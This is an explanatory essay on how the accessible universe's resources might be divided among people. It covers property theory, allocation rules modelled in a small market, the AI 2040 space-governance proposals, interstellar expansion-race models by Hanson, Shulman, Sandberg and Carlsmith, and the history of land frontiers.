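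A working group of the UN's space committee is drafting recommended principles on space resources, which it plans to finish in 2027. Meanwhile, as Sandler argues in *Governing Outer Space* (2025), activity in space is outpacing the rules, and international cooperation has declined since the first space race. NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the lunar south pole, and SpaceX has told investors about factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material.

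On November 3, 2026, President Trump declared the solar system and everything beyond it open to permanent settlement by Americans, in the White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026). The proclamation also calls space "the province of all humans". Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, said in an interview for Smith's *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026) that this phrase agrees with the 1967 treaty and does not make space a commons in the legal sense. The proclamation provides no money or instructions and promises settlement "consistent with" the country's international obligations, so it does not change the law.

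### Taking what nobody owns

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Whether a settler who takes a galaxy meets that condition depends on what the others want. If someone took 99% of the accessible universe, each of 8 billion people could still have 2.5 billion stars, which is more than enough for anyone with satiable wants, but a person with linear wants loses out with every galaxy that someone else takes.

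Locke also thought nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils. Stars give off their energy whether or not anyone collects it, so a contented owner who leaves a galaxy idle seems to be letting it spoil. This part of Locke's theory therefore favours people who are eager to use resources.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would come to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The idea that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them does not settle this. Nozick also saw a problem with requiring people to leave as good for others to take. If supplies are finite, someone eventually takes the last of them. The person before them therefore left too little, and so did everyone earlier, back to the first taker. With 20 billion galaxies and no prospect of more, a strict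 reading would forbid anyone to take even one.

Nozick therefore preferred a weaker condition, under which taking something is wrong only if it leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. This rules out taking the only waterhole in a desert and charging whatever you like for the water. But hardly anyone today would be worse off if a stranger owned a distant galaxy, so the condition would let fast settlers keep almost everything. It gives little weight to the hopes of an altruist who wanted to fill that galaxy with happy lives, because losing the chance to take something does not count as being made worse off.

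Other libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner, read the condition as giving each person an equal share of natural resources. The idea of common heritage goes further, because it makes everyone joint owners from the start. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed it to the UN for the deep seabed in 1967, and an international authority now issues contracts to explore for minerals there. If such a body governed galaxies, a person's wants would count only as far as she could influence it. This arrangement might suit people who want shared goods, since someone has to collect the money for them, but anyone who wanted to collect galaxies would have to apply for permission.

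### Eight rules and one small market

The market with a thousand people shows how much the choice of rule could matter. The ten eager people spend 90% of their budgets on distant resources, and the 990 contented ones spend 0.1%. The table gives the share of distant resources that the ten get, first if they are as rich as everyone else and then if each has only a tenth of the average near resources.

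| Rule | Whom it favours | Share for the ten, average wealth | Share for the ten, a tenth of average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | The fast and the eager | Up to 100% | Up to 100%, if they can afford probes |
| Auction | The rich and patient among the eager | 90% | 47% |
| Shares by existing wealth, saleable | The rich, then the eager | 90% | 47% |
| Equal shares, saleable | Eager buyers | 90% | 48% |
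| Equal shares, never saleable | The contented majority's descendants | 1% | 1% |
| Lottery with prizes nobody may sell | The lucky | 1% on average | 1% on average |
| Release in stages | Whoever is richest or most numerous later | Depends on the rule at each stage | Depends on the rule at each stage |
| Majority vote | The majority, or an organized minority | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Under first possession, contented people never send a probe, so the ten divide everything among themselves according to who arrives first. The contented majority gets no payment. Strength of desire matters only to the extent that it makes people hurry. Someone who would have paid more for a galaxy than anyone else gets nothing if she arrives a year late. The race may also use up resources.

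In an auction, the majority at least has a chance of being paid. If the ten together own 1 of the 1,000 near units, and the seller keeps the proceeds, their share is

(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.001 × 999) = 47%.

By Thomas Kwa's price estimates, an auction of the whole accessible universe would raise between $5 trillion and $500 trillion. A government that divided this equally would pay each person between $625 and $62,500, the same amount they would have received for selling an equal share of the universe. Auctioning the universe and dividing the proceeds equally is therefore almost the same policy as giving everyone an equal share they can freely resell, except that under the second policy each person must decide to sell.

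More surprisingly, the auction figures are also very close to those for equal saleable shares. Giving ten poor but eager people a full equal share of the galaxies raises their final holding only from 47% to 48%. Galaxies are so cheap that an equal share adds little to anyone's buying power, and who can buy the rest depends on what people own near Earth. If distant resources cost as much as near ones, equal shares would make a much bigger difference.

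If owners can sell, allotting galaxies by existing wealth and giving everyone the same share would leave the galaxies with nearly the same owners. The two rules differ more in who gets paid, since a poor person with an equal share has something to sell. The initial division still looks much less equal when it follows wealth. At present levels of wealth, each dollar would bring 4.4 million stars, and the world's billionaires, with about $15 trillion, would receive some 670 million galaxies.

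A ban on selling changes the result most, because the contented majority keeps 99% of the distant resources and passes them to its descendants. Some owners would leave their galaxies idle, while others, like the woman with two wants, would spend nearly all of a large holding on happy lives elsewhere. This rule gives most weight to the weak wishes of ordinary people, whether kind, vain or cruel, and to whatever their descendants come to want. If 6 to 12% of people are fanatics, as Althaus and colleagues estimate, they would start with the same fraction of the universe, and no one could ever buy them out.

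Such a ban would have to cover more than sales. An owner could otherwise lease her galaxy for a billion years, pledge it for a loan she never meant to repay, or promise to run it exactly as someone else wished. A law that stopped all of these would also stop many moral trades.

A government could also hand out galaxies by lottery, as some governments have done with land. If it drew each of the thousand units separately and banned resale, the ten would win about ten of them. If it drew one winner for everything, the winner would have a 99% chance of being contented and a 6 to 12% chance of being a fanatic. People with satiable wants would rather have one star for certain than a lottery ticket, so if they could sell their tickets before the draw, the eager would buy them cheaply.

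Releasing resources in stages is a way of applying one of the other rules repeatedly. With auctions, delay favours savers. A patient group that starts with a thousandth of all wealth, and whose wealth grows 1% a year faster than other people's, could buy very little in the first round but almost everything after a thousand years. With equal shares for everyone alive at each stage, delay favours groups that grow in number. Stages also let people correct a bad rule before they have given everything away. Waiting a thousand years puts only about one galaxy in five million out of reach.

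Under majority rule, the 990 contented people could give the other ten everything or nothing. In a market, a contented person who found digital minds distasteful would have to pay to keep galaxies free of them. She could vote for a ban without giving up anything, since she had no plans for the galaxies. Her mild distaste would count as much in the vote as an altruist's lifelong hope. A majority could also vote to tax itself for a shared good that nobody would fund alone.

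If most people did not care about the outcome, a small organized group could win the vote. The ten would need 491 more votes for a majority, so they could divide their payments among 491 people and give the other 499 nothing. In an open market, they would have to pay everyone who sold.

All these rules give claims to individual people. Negotiators might find it easier to divide space among countries, perhaps by population. China's government would then receive about a sixth of the accessible universe, or more than three billion galaxies, and its citizens' wants would matter only if the government chose to consult them. One critic feared that such a deal could give a single autocrat power over unimaginable numbers of future people.

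### The scheme in AI 2040

That critic was responding to the most detailed public proposal for dividing the galaxies. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which six writers published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, companies in many countries develop AI slowly and openly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Humanity then decides what to do with space.

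The space material appears in an epilogue and a separate supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, the team took this material out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, people receive claims on space and can trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and ownership of the cosmos comes to reflect the wealth people held before advanced AI. The poorest are rich by 2026 standards but never catch up. The thousand-person market produces the same pattern. The plan also includes universal rights, with bans on slavery and torture wherever people settle.

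The team considered several ways to soften this result, including releasing resources in tranches, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Among ten billion people, the first tranche would give each person a fifth of a galaxy, or about 20 billion stars. If the waits kept growing tenfold, the tenth tranche would come after ten billion years. By then the expansion of space would have carried most of the remaining galaxies out of reach, unless probes had already gone out to hold them for later owners.

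Another suggestion is a waiting period before anyone may sell, which the supplement describes as somewhat paternalistic. It would protect people who might sell for quick cash before they understood what they had. It would also allow time for people's wants to change and for prices to settle. But unless the law also banned promises to sell later, an eager buyer could pay today for a transfer on the first permitted day. People who needed money soonest would be the most likely to accept, and they would get less for a promise than for an immediate sale.

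A third idea would reserve 10% of resources for people who had behaved altruistically. This helps altruists more when they face competition. If ten altruists are the only eager buyers in the thousand-person market, they already get 90% of the distant resources, and the reserve raises that to 91%. If they compete with ninety equally eager collectors and makers of copies, the reserve raises their share from 9.9% to 18%.

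But the ninety would have a strong incentive to behave altruistically until the judges decided. If they all qualified, the altruists would be back at 9.9%. Judges could look at what people did before anyone knew of the reward, which is harder to fake, but that would leave out people who had been too young or too poor to do much.

One reader doubted that contented people would sell their shares, since there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a few of them. In the worked example of a market, the price falls until the buyers can afford everything on sale. But each seller then gains less than 1%, which may not be enough to persuade someone who likes the idea of owning a galaxy or being worshipped in one. If many people felt that way, saleable shares would work more like unsaleable ones.

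Another critic wanted to prevent permanent inequality by making shares impossible to sell or by leaving most of space unallocated. Under the second proposal, people would divide everything within 1,000 light years now and assign each further shell of 1,000 light years later, by whatever contest or civic process seemed fair at the time. The first shell would hold about ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, half of the accessible universe lies in the outermost fifth of the shells, so nearly all the important decisions would come late. Reaching the edge at 16.5 billion light years would take 16.5 million rounds, which would give people plenty of time to fix mistakes but also give one group plenty of time to gain control of the process.

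Any of these schemes would fail if settlers could ignore it. If someone seized another person's galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might not want to go to war over it when they did. The supplement suggests that every probe could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from taking what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The nightwatchman would have to be stronger than anything else in its star system, monitor large industry there, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between people too far apart to check on each other.

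The scheme's drawbacks are a great deal of surveillance and rules that may be very hard to change. A flaw in one nightwatchman could affect every colony if they were all identical, though making them all different would raise the chance that at least one had a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. First possession needs much less surveillance and enforcement, so it is the likely result if people cannot agree on how to enforce any other rule.

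### Copying people to gain shares

Equal shares raise the problem of who counts as a person. If a digital person can copy herself and each copy receives a share, she can increase her holdings by making more of herself. In a world of 1,000 people, someone who made 999 copies would control

1,000 ÷ 1,999 = 50%

of everything. If the world decided by majority vote instead, the same copies would give her 1,000 votes out of 1,999, and with them all of the galaxies.

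Copies might take very little time or energy to make. If one person and her copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber today's humanity after 33 days. At 10 watts each, eight billion of them would use 80 billion watts, less than 1% of the power that people use now. If resources were divided equally per person, they would get half of the accessible universe.

If everyone did the same, nobody would gain. Each of the 1,000 people would have 999 copies, and together they would still receive a thousandth of the total, but the total would now support a million people. The share of anyone who refused to make copies would fall a thousandfold. Under this rule the surplus goes to those most willing to multiply, who may want company, influence or more territory. Biological parents could increase their families' share in the same way by having children, but more slowly.

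A government could try to prevent this by fixing the list of claimants on a certain date. People would then rush to make copies before the date, unless it had already passed when the government announced it. Everyone born after the date would depend on inheritance or gifts.

It could also count all copies of one person as a single claimant, as the critic who wanted unsaleable shares proposed. But copies become less alike over time, and someone could deliberately alter hers until they passed as new people. Any test strict enough to exclude those copies might also exclude real children, who resemble their parents too.

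A simpler rule would require anyone who creates a new person to provide for them from their own share. The woman with 999 copies would gain no territory by copying herself. She would have to divide her two and a half Milky Ways a thousand ways, leaving each of them 250 million stars, which is still ample for ordinary living. The rule would become harsh only after many generations, when some people would inherit almost nothing because their ancestors had created so many people. It also wouldn't solve the problem of votes, since a copy with few stars would still have as much say as anyone else.

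### Acting before the rule arrives

People can respond to a rule of ownership before it exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, has said he is saving money to buy galaxies (Landymore, *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, 2026). This makes sense only if people can one day exchange today's wealth for distant space. If everyone instead held an equal share that they could not sell, his extra savings would buy no galaxies.

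If people expected shares in proportion to wealth, those who cared most about the long-term future would have the strongest reason to stop helping people now. At 4.4 million stars to the dollar, someone who gave $10,000 to charity just before the division would give up 44 billion stars, nearly half the number in the Milky Way. Anyone who had already been generous would also have less say in how the surplus was used. The reserve for altruistic conduct in *AI 2040* would partly correct this.

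A rule that rewards whoever is ahead on a particular day also penalizes delay. Suppose a company leads in AI and expects its lead to bring it a thousandth of the galaxies, or 20 million of them. If it spent an extra year on safety testing and lost half of that lead, it would lose ten million galaxies, while civilization as a whole would lose about three galaxies because of the expansion of space. The supplement to *AI 2040* warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position, when they most need to cooperate on safety.

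Agreeing on a rule early could reduce these incentives, especially if the rule ignored anything people gained in the meantime. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on a legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also says there is value in starting soon, but that the path to making a real difference is much less clear than in some of the areas 80,000 Hours recommends most strongly.

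An early agreement could be easier to reach because few people yet know which rule would favour them. But people will trust it only if they expect later governments to keep it, and those who have pulled ahead by then will have the most to gain from reopening it.

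## Would the fastest expanders take everything first?

If no agreement about ownership holds and each galaxy goes to whoever reaches it first, expansionists, who value spreading for its own sake, might beat everyone who wants galaxies for some further purpose. The outcome depends on how much pursuing a further purpose slows settlers down.

### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled such a race to see whether it could explain why astronomers find no sign of aliens. In his model, a "seed" lands at a star and builds a colony from the material there, and the colony launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, colonists differ in what they want, and each colony chooses its own strategy.

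A family of colonies that stays s years at each star, then flies x light years at speed v, advances at an average speed of

x ÷ (s + x/v).

A longer stay produces more seeds but slows the family down. As an illustration, say that a colony's resources double every ten years, starting with enough for one seed. Each hop is ten light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in a hundred survives it. A colony that stays 100 years launches about 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive, and its family advances at

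10 ÷ (100 + 20) = 0.083

of the speed of light. A colony that leaves after 66 years launches about 100 seeds, of which one survives. That is just enough to continue the family, which now advances at 0.116 of the speed of light, 40% faster.

Any family with offspring to spare can trade them for speed in this way, so the front eventually consists of families that have already done so. Hanson proves that at a stable front, an average of only one seed from each star survives to found a colony. Colonists there would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, doubling its resistance to damage raises the odds to one in a million, so it is worth using up to a million times as many resources per seed.

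Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of the mass of stars. A slower wave could live on these leftovers. If it moved at 79% of the speed of the first wave, it would at any time have reached about half the volume that the first wave had (0.79³ = 0.49).

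This outcome needs many generations of colonies, so that selection has time to work. It also needs values that vary or mutate, and colonies free to act on them.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In his 2012 reply, Carl Shulman imagines two civilizations that start expanding from neighbouring places at about the same time, with nobody else in the accessible universe. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for happy lives.

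The drawback of this plan is that each probe must carry extra data specifying its purpose. Any self-replicating probe needs artificial intelligence, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data. An instruction to create happy lives later, or simply to obey orders sent later, might add a billionth to that. The engines, fuel and shielding probably weigh far more than the data, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow a probe by only a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive less than four days late.

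In an endless universe, even this small handicap would eventually let the faster side surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond. But the accessible universe is limited, so expansion ends before the handicap can build up. Values would also change less than in animals, since computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

Shulman accepts that both sides might burn resources at first to expand faster. The Eudaimonians would do so whenever they gained more than they used up, and would stop as fewer places remained to claim. The Locusts would never stop, and might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching the front. If each side took half of the universe and wasted nothing, the result could still be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

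Hanson agreed that settlers who held much of the early front could keep much of the final territory, but thought doing so would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He also doubted that many people would fund Locusts, since launching the first probes takes a huge effort and pure replication is a poor cause for attracting support.

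### Few generations and a speed limit

Later engineering studies support Shulman on the number of generations. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes directly at every reachable galaxy instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and a rocket for slowing down. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to settle every reachable star, so selection would have very little effect.

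The launches take little energy. The table assumes that collectors around the Sun turn a third of its light into usable power, that the launchers waste half of that, and that only bright galaxies count as targets.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the energy for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
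| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Speed matters a great deal, since probes at half the speed of light reach only 3% as many galaxies as the fastest ones. But *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that even very fast expansion takes only a tiny fraction of the resources it can reach. Dust and radiation also set a practical limit on speed, and once two rivals both fly at that limit, neither can go faster by spending more. They might still waste resources by launching vast numbers of probes, each with a small chance of arriving first.

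Sandberg shows that below the limit, the group with more resources wins everything if both groups start together and can see what the other is doing. It sends probes as heavy as its rival's to the same places and uses its surplus to make them faster. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but it would have to do so in secret, because otherwise the stronger group could do the same.

Shulman's argument therefore depends on luck mattering more than the handicap. In a perfectly predictable race, a side that arrived four days late would lose every contested galaxy. Shulman expects meteorites, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars to outweigh such a small gap, but does not calculate the share that the Eudaimonians would lose. A simple model gives a rough estimate. It assumes that both sides travel at the same speed, that one side has a fixed delay, and that chance shifts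 each probe's arrival time by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of a thousand years.

| Delay | Chance that the delayed side arrives first |
|---|---|
| Four days | 49.9997% |
| 1 year | 49.97% |
| 100 years | 47% |
| 1,000 years | 24% |
| 10,000 years | Practically zero |

If the two sides contested all 20 billion accessible galaxies, a four-day delay would lose the Eudaimonians about 56,000 of the 10 billion they could otherwise expect. Carrying a purpose is therefore almost no disadvantage. But if a rival were already on its way, spending 10,000 years deciding which purpose to carry could lose humanity nearly all the galaxies. Humanity can safely wait a million years only if nobody else is racing.

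Launching first is not always best, however. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for about a year's delay, so a group whose technology is still improving should wait. A Locust that simply rushed outwards could also lose to a settler who gathered resources on the way, as in Sandberg's example of a race to a target 200 light years away. One group launches at once with 80% of a solar system's resources and arrives after 240 years. The other can at first manage only 55% of the speed of light, but it spends some years collecting resources from nearby stars before its final dash and arrives after 214 years.

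### Values that cannot copy the winner

Shulman's Eudaimonians lose little because they are willing to do everything the Locusts do until the race is over, but not all values allow that. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay from 2023, states that, other things equal, values which favour expansion will end up with more territory. Someone who dislikes causing "space pollution", for instance, will probably spread less than someone who loves spreading.

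According to the essay, selection within a civilization is probably much stronger than selection between civilizations, unless the civilization fixes its values early. The essay describes the principle as trivially true but the strength of the effect as very uncertain, and cites Shulman's argument as a good reason to think it might be weak. One reader pointed out that strong selection requires many different agents competing for a long time, and thought the people now trying to control advanced AI were more grabby than average, but not drastically so.

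In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines which values would put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. He starts from what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maximizing machine can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what it finally builds. The two can also agree not to waste resources on the race, since both need some left at the end.

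A Locust has no reason to make that agreement, because it wants to burn the resources. Carlsmith imagines one that burns a galaxy to reach the next 1% faster. Over a billion light years, a 1% advantage would put it about ten million years ahead. The Eudaimonians could match it only by burning as much, and they would refuse once burning a hundred galaxies gained them only fifty new ones. Carlsmith and Shulman do conflict here, and who is right depends on how much energy probes need to get close to the speed limit. If they need little energy, as Sandberg's calculations suggest, the Locust gains almost nothing by burning its galaxies.

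Other handicaps would remain even if speed were cheap. Carlsmith's examples include:

- rules against lying, stealing or breaking promises, which a rival may ignore;
- harm along the way, if the most competitive strategy involves suffering or tyranny;
- caution, when a rival acts without checking whether it is making a mistake;
- the need to protect fragile biological humans.

How much a group loses by ruling out a method depends on whether it has a good alternative. Suppose the best software for steering a probe feels distress whenever it runs short of energy. A group that refuses to create such minds loses little if painless software works almost as well, but may lose everything if painless software makes its probes 1% slower. A reader of the essay on grabby values compared this to climbing a mountain, where someone who rejects one path can still reach the summit if there are others.

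Direct launches make impatience less of a disadvantage. In Hanson's model, colonists who stopped to enjoy each star would soon fall behind. With direct launches, they would have to delay their enjoyment for only a few hours of sunlight, and could then use their home star as they liked while the probes flew on. People would still lose out if they wanted to travel in person or refused to send out machines they could not supervise.

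Settlers must also keep what they claim. Sandberg assumes that they can, since an owner could destroy a galaxy's resources rather than surrender them, leaving the attacker with a loss. But this would not deter an attacker who wanted the resources destroyed. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so guessed that ignoring Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Another objection was that the most efficient structures in space may be large, slow and easy to hit.

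Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to stop anyone from creating agents with Locust-like values. This frightens him too, because a power strong enough to enforce those limits could become a tyranny or stop all growth and learning. He also thinks a Locust world might be less empty than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious if all sufficiently intelligent minds are.

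### Who wants to expand today?

Few people who call for the settlement of space seem to want territory for its own sake. The Russian cosmists, thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, wanted it to house particular lives. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, thought humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors, and he looked to other worlds for room to house them. His want was enormous but could be satisfied, since roughly 117 billion people have ever been born and giving each of them a star would take about one Milky Way. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer, had a more open-ended hope that perfected beings would spread through the universe and replace primitive life that suffers. That makes him closer to a Eudaimonian than a Locust.

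Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, also talks about people. In 2019 he said that a trillion humans in the solar system would include "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins". At 100 watts each, a trillion human bodies would use 100 terawatts, about one four-trillionth of the Sun's output.

Elon Musk has often spoken of preserving "the light of consciousness", and since 2002 his rocket company SpaceX has aimed to make humanity a multiplanetary species. The Chinese space blogger NASA爱好者 (2026), in *SpaceX的终极赌注* ("SpaceX's ultimate bet"), describes a pay package tied to these ambitions. One award requires SpaceX to reach a value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The other requires data centres in space that use at least 100 terawatts, which is as much power as Bezos's trillion human bodies would use.

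The first condition requires people to live on Mars, but the second can be met however the data centres are used. An agent that cared only about building more of these data centres, without limit, would be fairly close to a Locust. Musk appears to want more than that, since he has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people and superintelligent machines live together in plenty, the best picture of a future with AI.

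Musk's plans have also changed with what is practical. *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that SpaceX has shifted its focus to the Moon because it would be "much faster to complete a moon city". Someone who valued Mars for its own sake would be less willing to switch. Robots would build the settlement before people arrived, so machines might occupy a place long before anyone knew what sort of lives would be lived there.

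Carlsmith worries that means can turn into ends. A company that rewards growth for long enough may come to value growth itself, even if its founder wanted cities full of people. He also mentions the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism already tends toward the pursuit of power for its own sake. If that is right, expansionists could become common without anyone setting out to create them.

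### A lead inside the solar system

Competition near Earth might decide the outcome before any probe leaves for another star. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the mix of personalities on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. According to his *Biting Evolution Bullets*, that era begins when competitive interstellar colonization becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces from there can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, rule-breakers can escape, and competition can no longer be contained. Hanson thinks a strong, lasting central government might prevent this, but is far from sure that it would be worth the risk of totalitarian rule.

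The industry needed for large-scale launches could grow very quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury could dismantle the planet in 31 years and turn half of it into a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would supply power to mine material for more, so most of the planet would disappear in the last four years. Expanding the collecting area from one square kilometre to 4 × 10¹⁶ takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average.

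At that rate, a group that started one year before an equally capable rival would have 3.4 times as much power. If both kept growing until they were using all the available sunlight, the leader would have 77% of it, or 92% with a two-year lead. The rival might not notice in time, since the early stages could look like ordinary asteroid mining.

By Sandberg's reasoning, the group with 77% would win every galaxy if more power still meant more speed. But if both groups could reach the same speed limit, the smaller group's 23% would be enough to launch probes to all the galaxies within fusion range in 26 hours instead of six. In the model of random arrivals, a delay that short makes almost no difference. A lead inside the solar system would then decide who gets the galaxies only if the leader used it to stop others from launching.

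Whoever leads the competition for the Sun's energy might well be able to shade its rivals by putting collectors closer to the Sun, or attack their launchers. Rivals could not easily escape by leaving early. A small group heading for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would probably need powerful lasers near Earth to push its ship, and the leader could block the beam. One writer on space governance guesses that there is a 70% chance that events on Earth, including the development of AI, will determine humanity's long-term course, and a 30% chance that competition for the Sun's energy will, which leaves almost no chance that an interstellar race will.

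A coalition of contented people could also use such a lead to keep expansionists at home, even if it wanted nothing from distant space. But it would have to control almost all of the Sun's output, because a group that escaped its control could use just 0.1% of that output to launch fusion probes to 762 million galaxies in 250 days.

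## What does the history of frontiers show about who claims open resources?

Nobody has yet competed to claim galaxies, but governments have often opened land to settlers or given out claims that people could sell. People already lived on most of this "unowned" land, and the governments took it from them by force or the threat of force. According to the encyclopedia article *Land Policies*, American land policy rested from the beginning on dispossessing native peoples. Georgia, for example, raffled off Cherokee land to white settlers in 1832, and soldiers marched the Cherokee west a few years later. Who got the land therefore depended first on who had the stronger army. History can still show which members of the winning side went to the frontier, and what happened to the claims of those who stayed at home.

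### Who went

In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that frontier life made Americans individualistic. Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tested this in *Frontier Culture* (2020) by measuring how long each American county was on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. Frontier parents gave their children unusual names more often than other parents did, which the three economists treat as a sign of individualism. Long after 1890, counties with more time on the frontier remained more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. The paper annoyed many historians, and even Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis*, which takes no side in the dispute, describes Turner's idea as outdated.

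Such a difference can arise because individualists are more likely to move to the frontier or because living there makes people more individualistic. Bazzi and colleagues found evidence of both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a population is individualistic and that individualists are twice as likely as others to leave for the frontier. They will make up a third of the emigrants. If half the people on the frontier are later individualistic, selective migration explains about 13 points of the 30-point difference from the original population, and life on the frontier explains the other 17.

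In *Those Who Stayed*, Knudsen (2019) isolated selection by studying Scandinavians before they left for North America. Children were more likely to emigrate later if their parents chose unusual names, lived without other relatives, or had weak ties to their birthplaces. Knudsen attributes this to such people losing less when they left their social networks. Selection was weaker when circumstances reduced that loss.

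A later version, *Those Who Stayed* (2021), covers 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million people who stayed. With the invented fractions above, individualists would go from 20% of the original population to 33% of the new country and 18% of the old one. Selective emigration can therefore change a new society much more than the old one, and in space the new places would contain nearly all the resources.

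But Knudsen measured willingness to leave home, which is different from wanting more land. Someone can launch a probe from near the Sun without leaving anyone behind. If Knudsen's explanation is right, a race between probes would favour individualists much less than emigration did, and would mainly favour people willing to pay for the launch.

Religious settlers came closer to claiming land for a larger purpose. About 20,000 people, many of them Puritans who hoped to build a godly society, sailed from England to New England in the 1630s. Over the whole century, about six times as many English people went to the tobacco colonies around Chesapeake Bay, mostly as young servants under contract. Yet by 1700 each region had roughly 90,000 to 100,000 colonists, because the New Englanders had come as families to a healthier place and had many children.

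By 1662, so many children of New England's Puritan founders had never reported a conversion experience that ministers relaxed the rules on whose babies they could baptize. A group can win territory for its values and then see those values weaken within two generations. Machines that check copies of their instructions should drift less from their original purpose.

The Mormons went west partly because mobs and state officials had driven them out of Missouri and Illinois. Their first party reached the Salt Lake Valley in 1847, and about 70,000 people followed before the railroad arrived in 1869, many with loans from a church fund for poor converts. Their leader, Brigham Young, refused to let anyone buy or sell the first plots. Families drew lots for them and had to farm the land to keep it.

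Both groups went because they wanted to live by their own rules, not because they wanted more land than other people did. They accepted places that richer or less committed settlers had passed over. Distant galaxies might appeal to similar groups even if their members had modest material wants.

### The cost of racing

The Homestead Act of 1862 gave 160 acres to settlers who lived on the land and farmed it for five years. According to University of Nebraska Press' *Excerpt* (2024), from a book on Great Plains homesteaders, nearly three million people tried and 1.6 million succeeded, claiming 285 million acres. The country had 31 million people in 1860 and 76 million in 1900, so most Americans never tried to claim a farm even when the land was almost free.

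Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that giving land to whoever arrives first can waste most of its value. Suppose a farm costs $1,000 to set up, the interest rate is 5%, and a plot's yearly income grows by 2% a year as towns and railroads come closer. Settling a year earlier brings in one more year of income but costs $50 in interest, so the best time to start is when the income reaches $50. With rivals about, nobody can afford to wait that long. A plot that now yields y dollars a year is worth

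y ÷ (0.05 − 0.02),

which covers the $1,000 cost as soon as y is $30. Someone will therefore settle at that point, about 26 years too early. The winner spends as much as the land is worth and gains nothing from getting it free.

Dean Lueck showed in 1995 that a race to claim land wastes less when the claimants have different costs. Suppose one settler can set up a farm for $800 and everyone else needs $1,000. The others would arrive once the land was worth $1,000, so the first settler only has to claim it just before then, for a gain of $200. Without rivals, that settler would have waited another 14 years, and being free to wait would have been worth about $260, so racing wastes less than a quarter of the possible gain. By this reasoning, a race for galaxies would waste most if the leading claimants were evenly matched. Contented people would not take part, but an expansionist might start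 earlier than these models predict.

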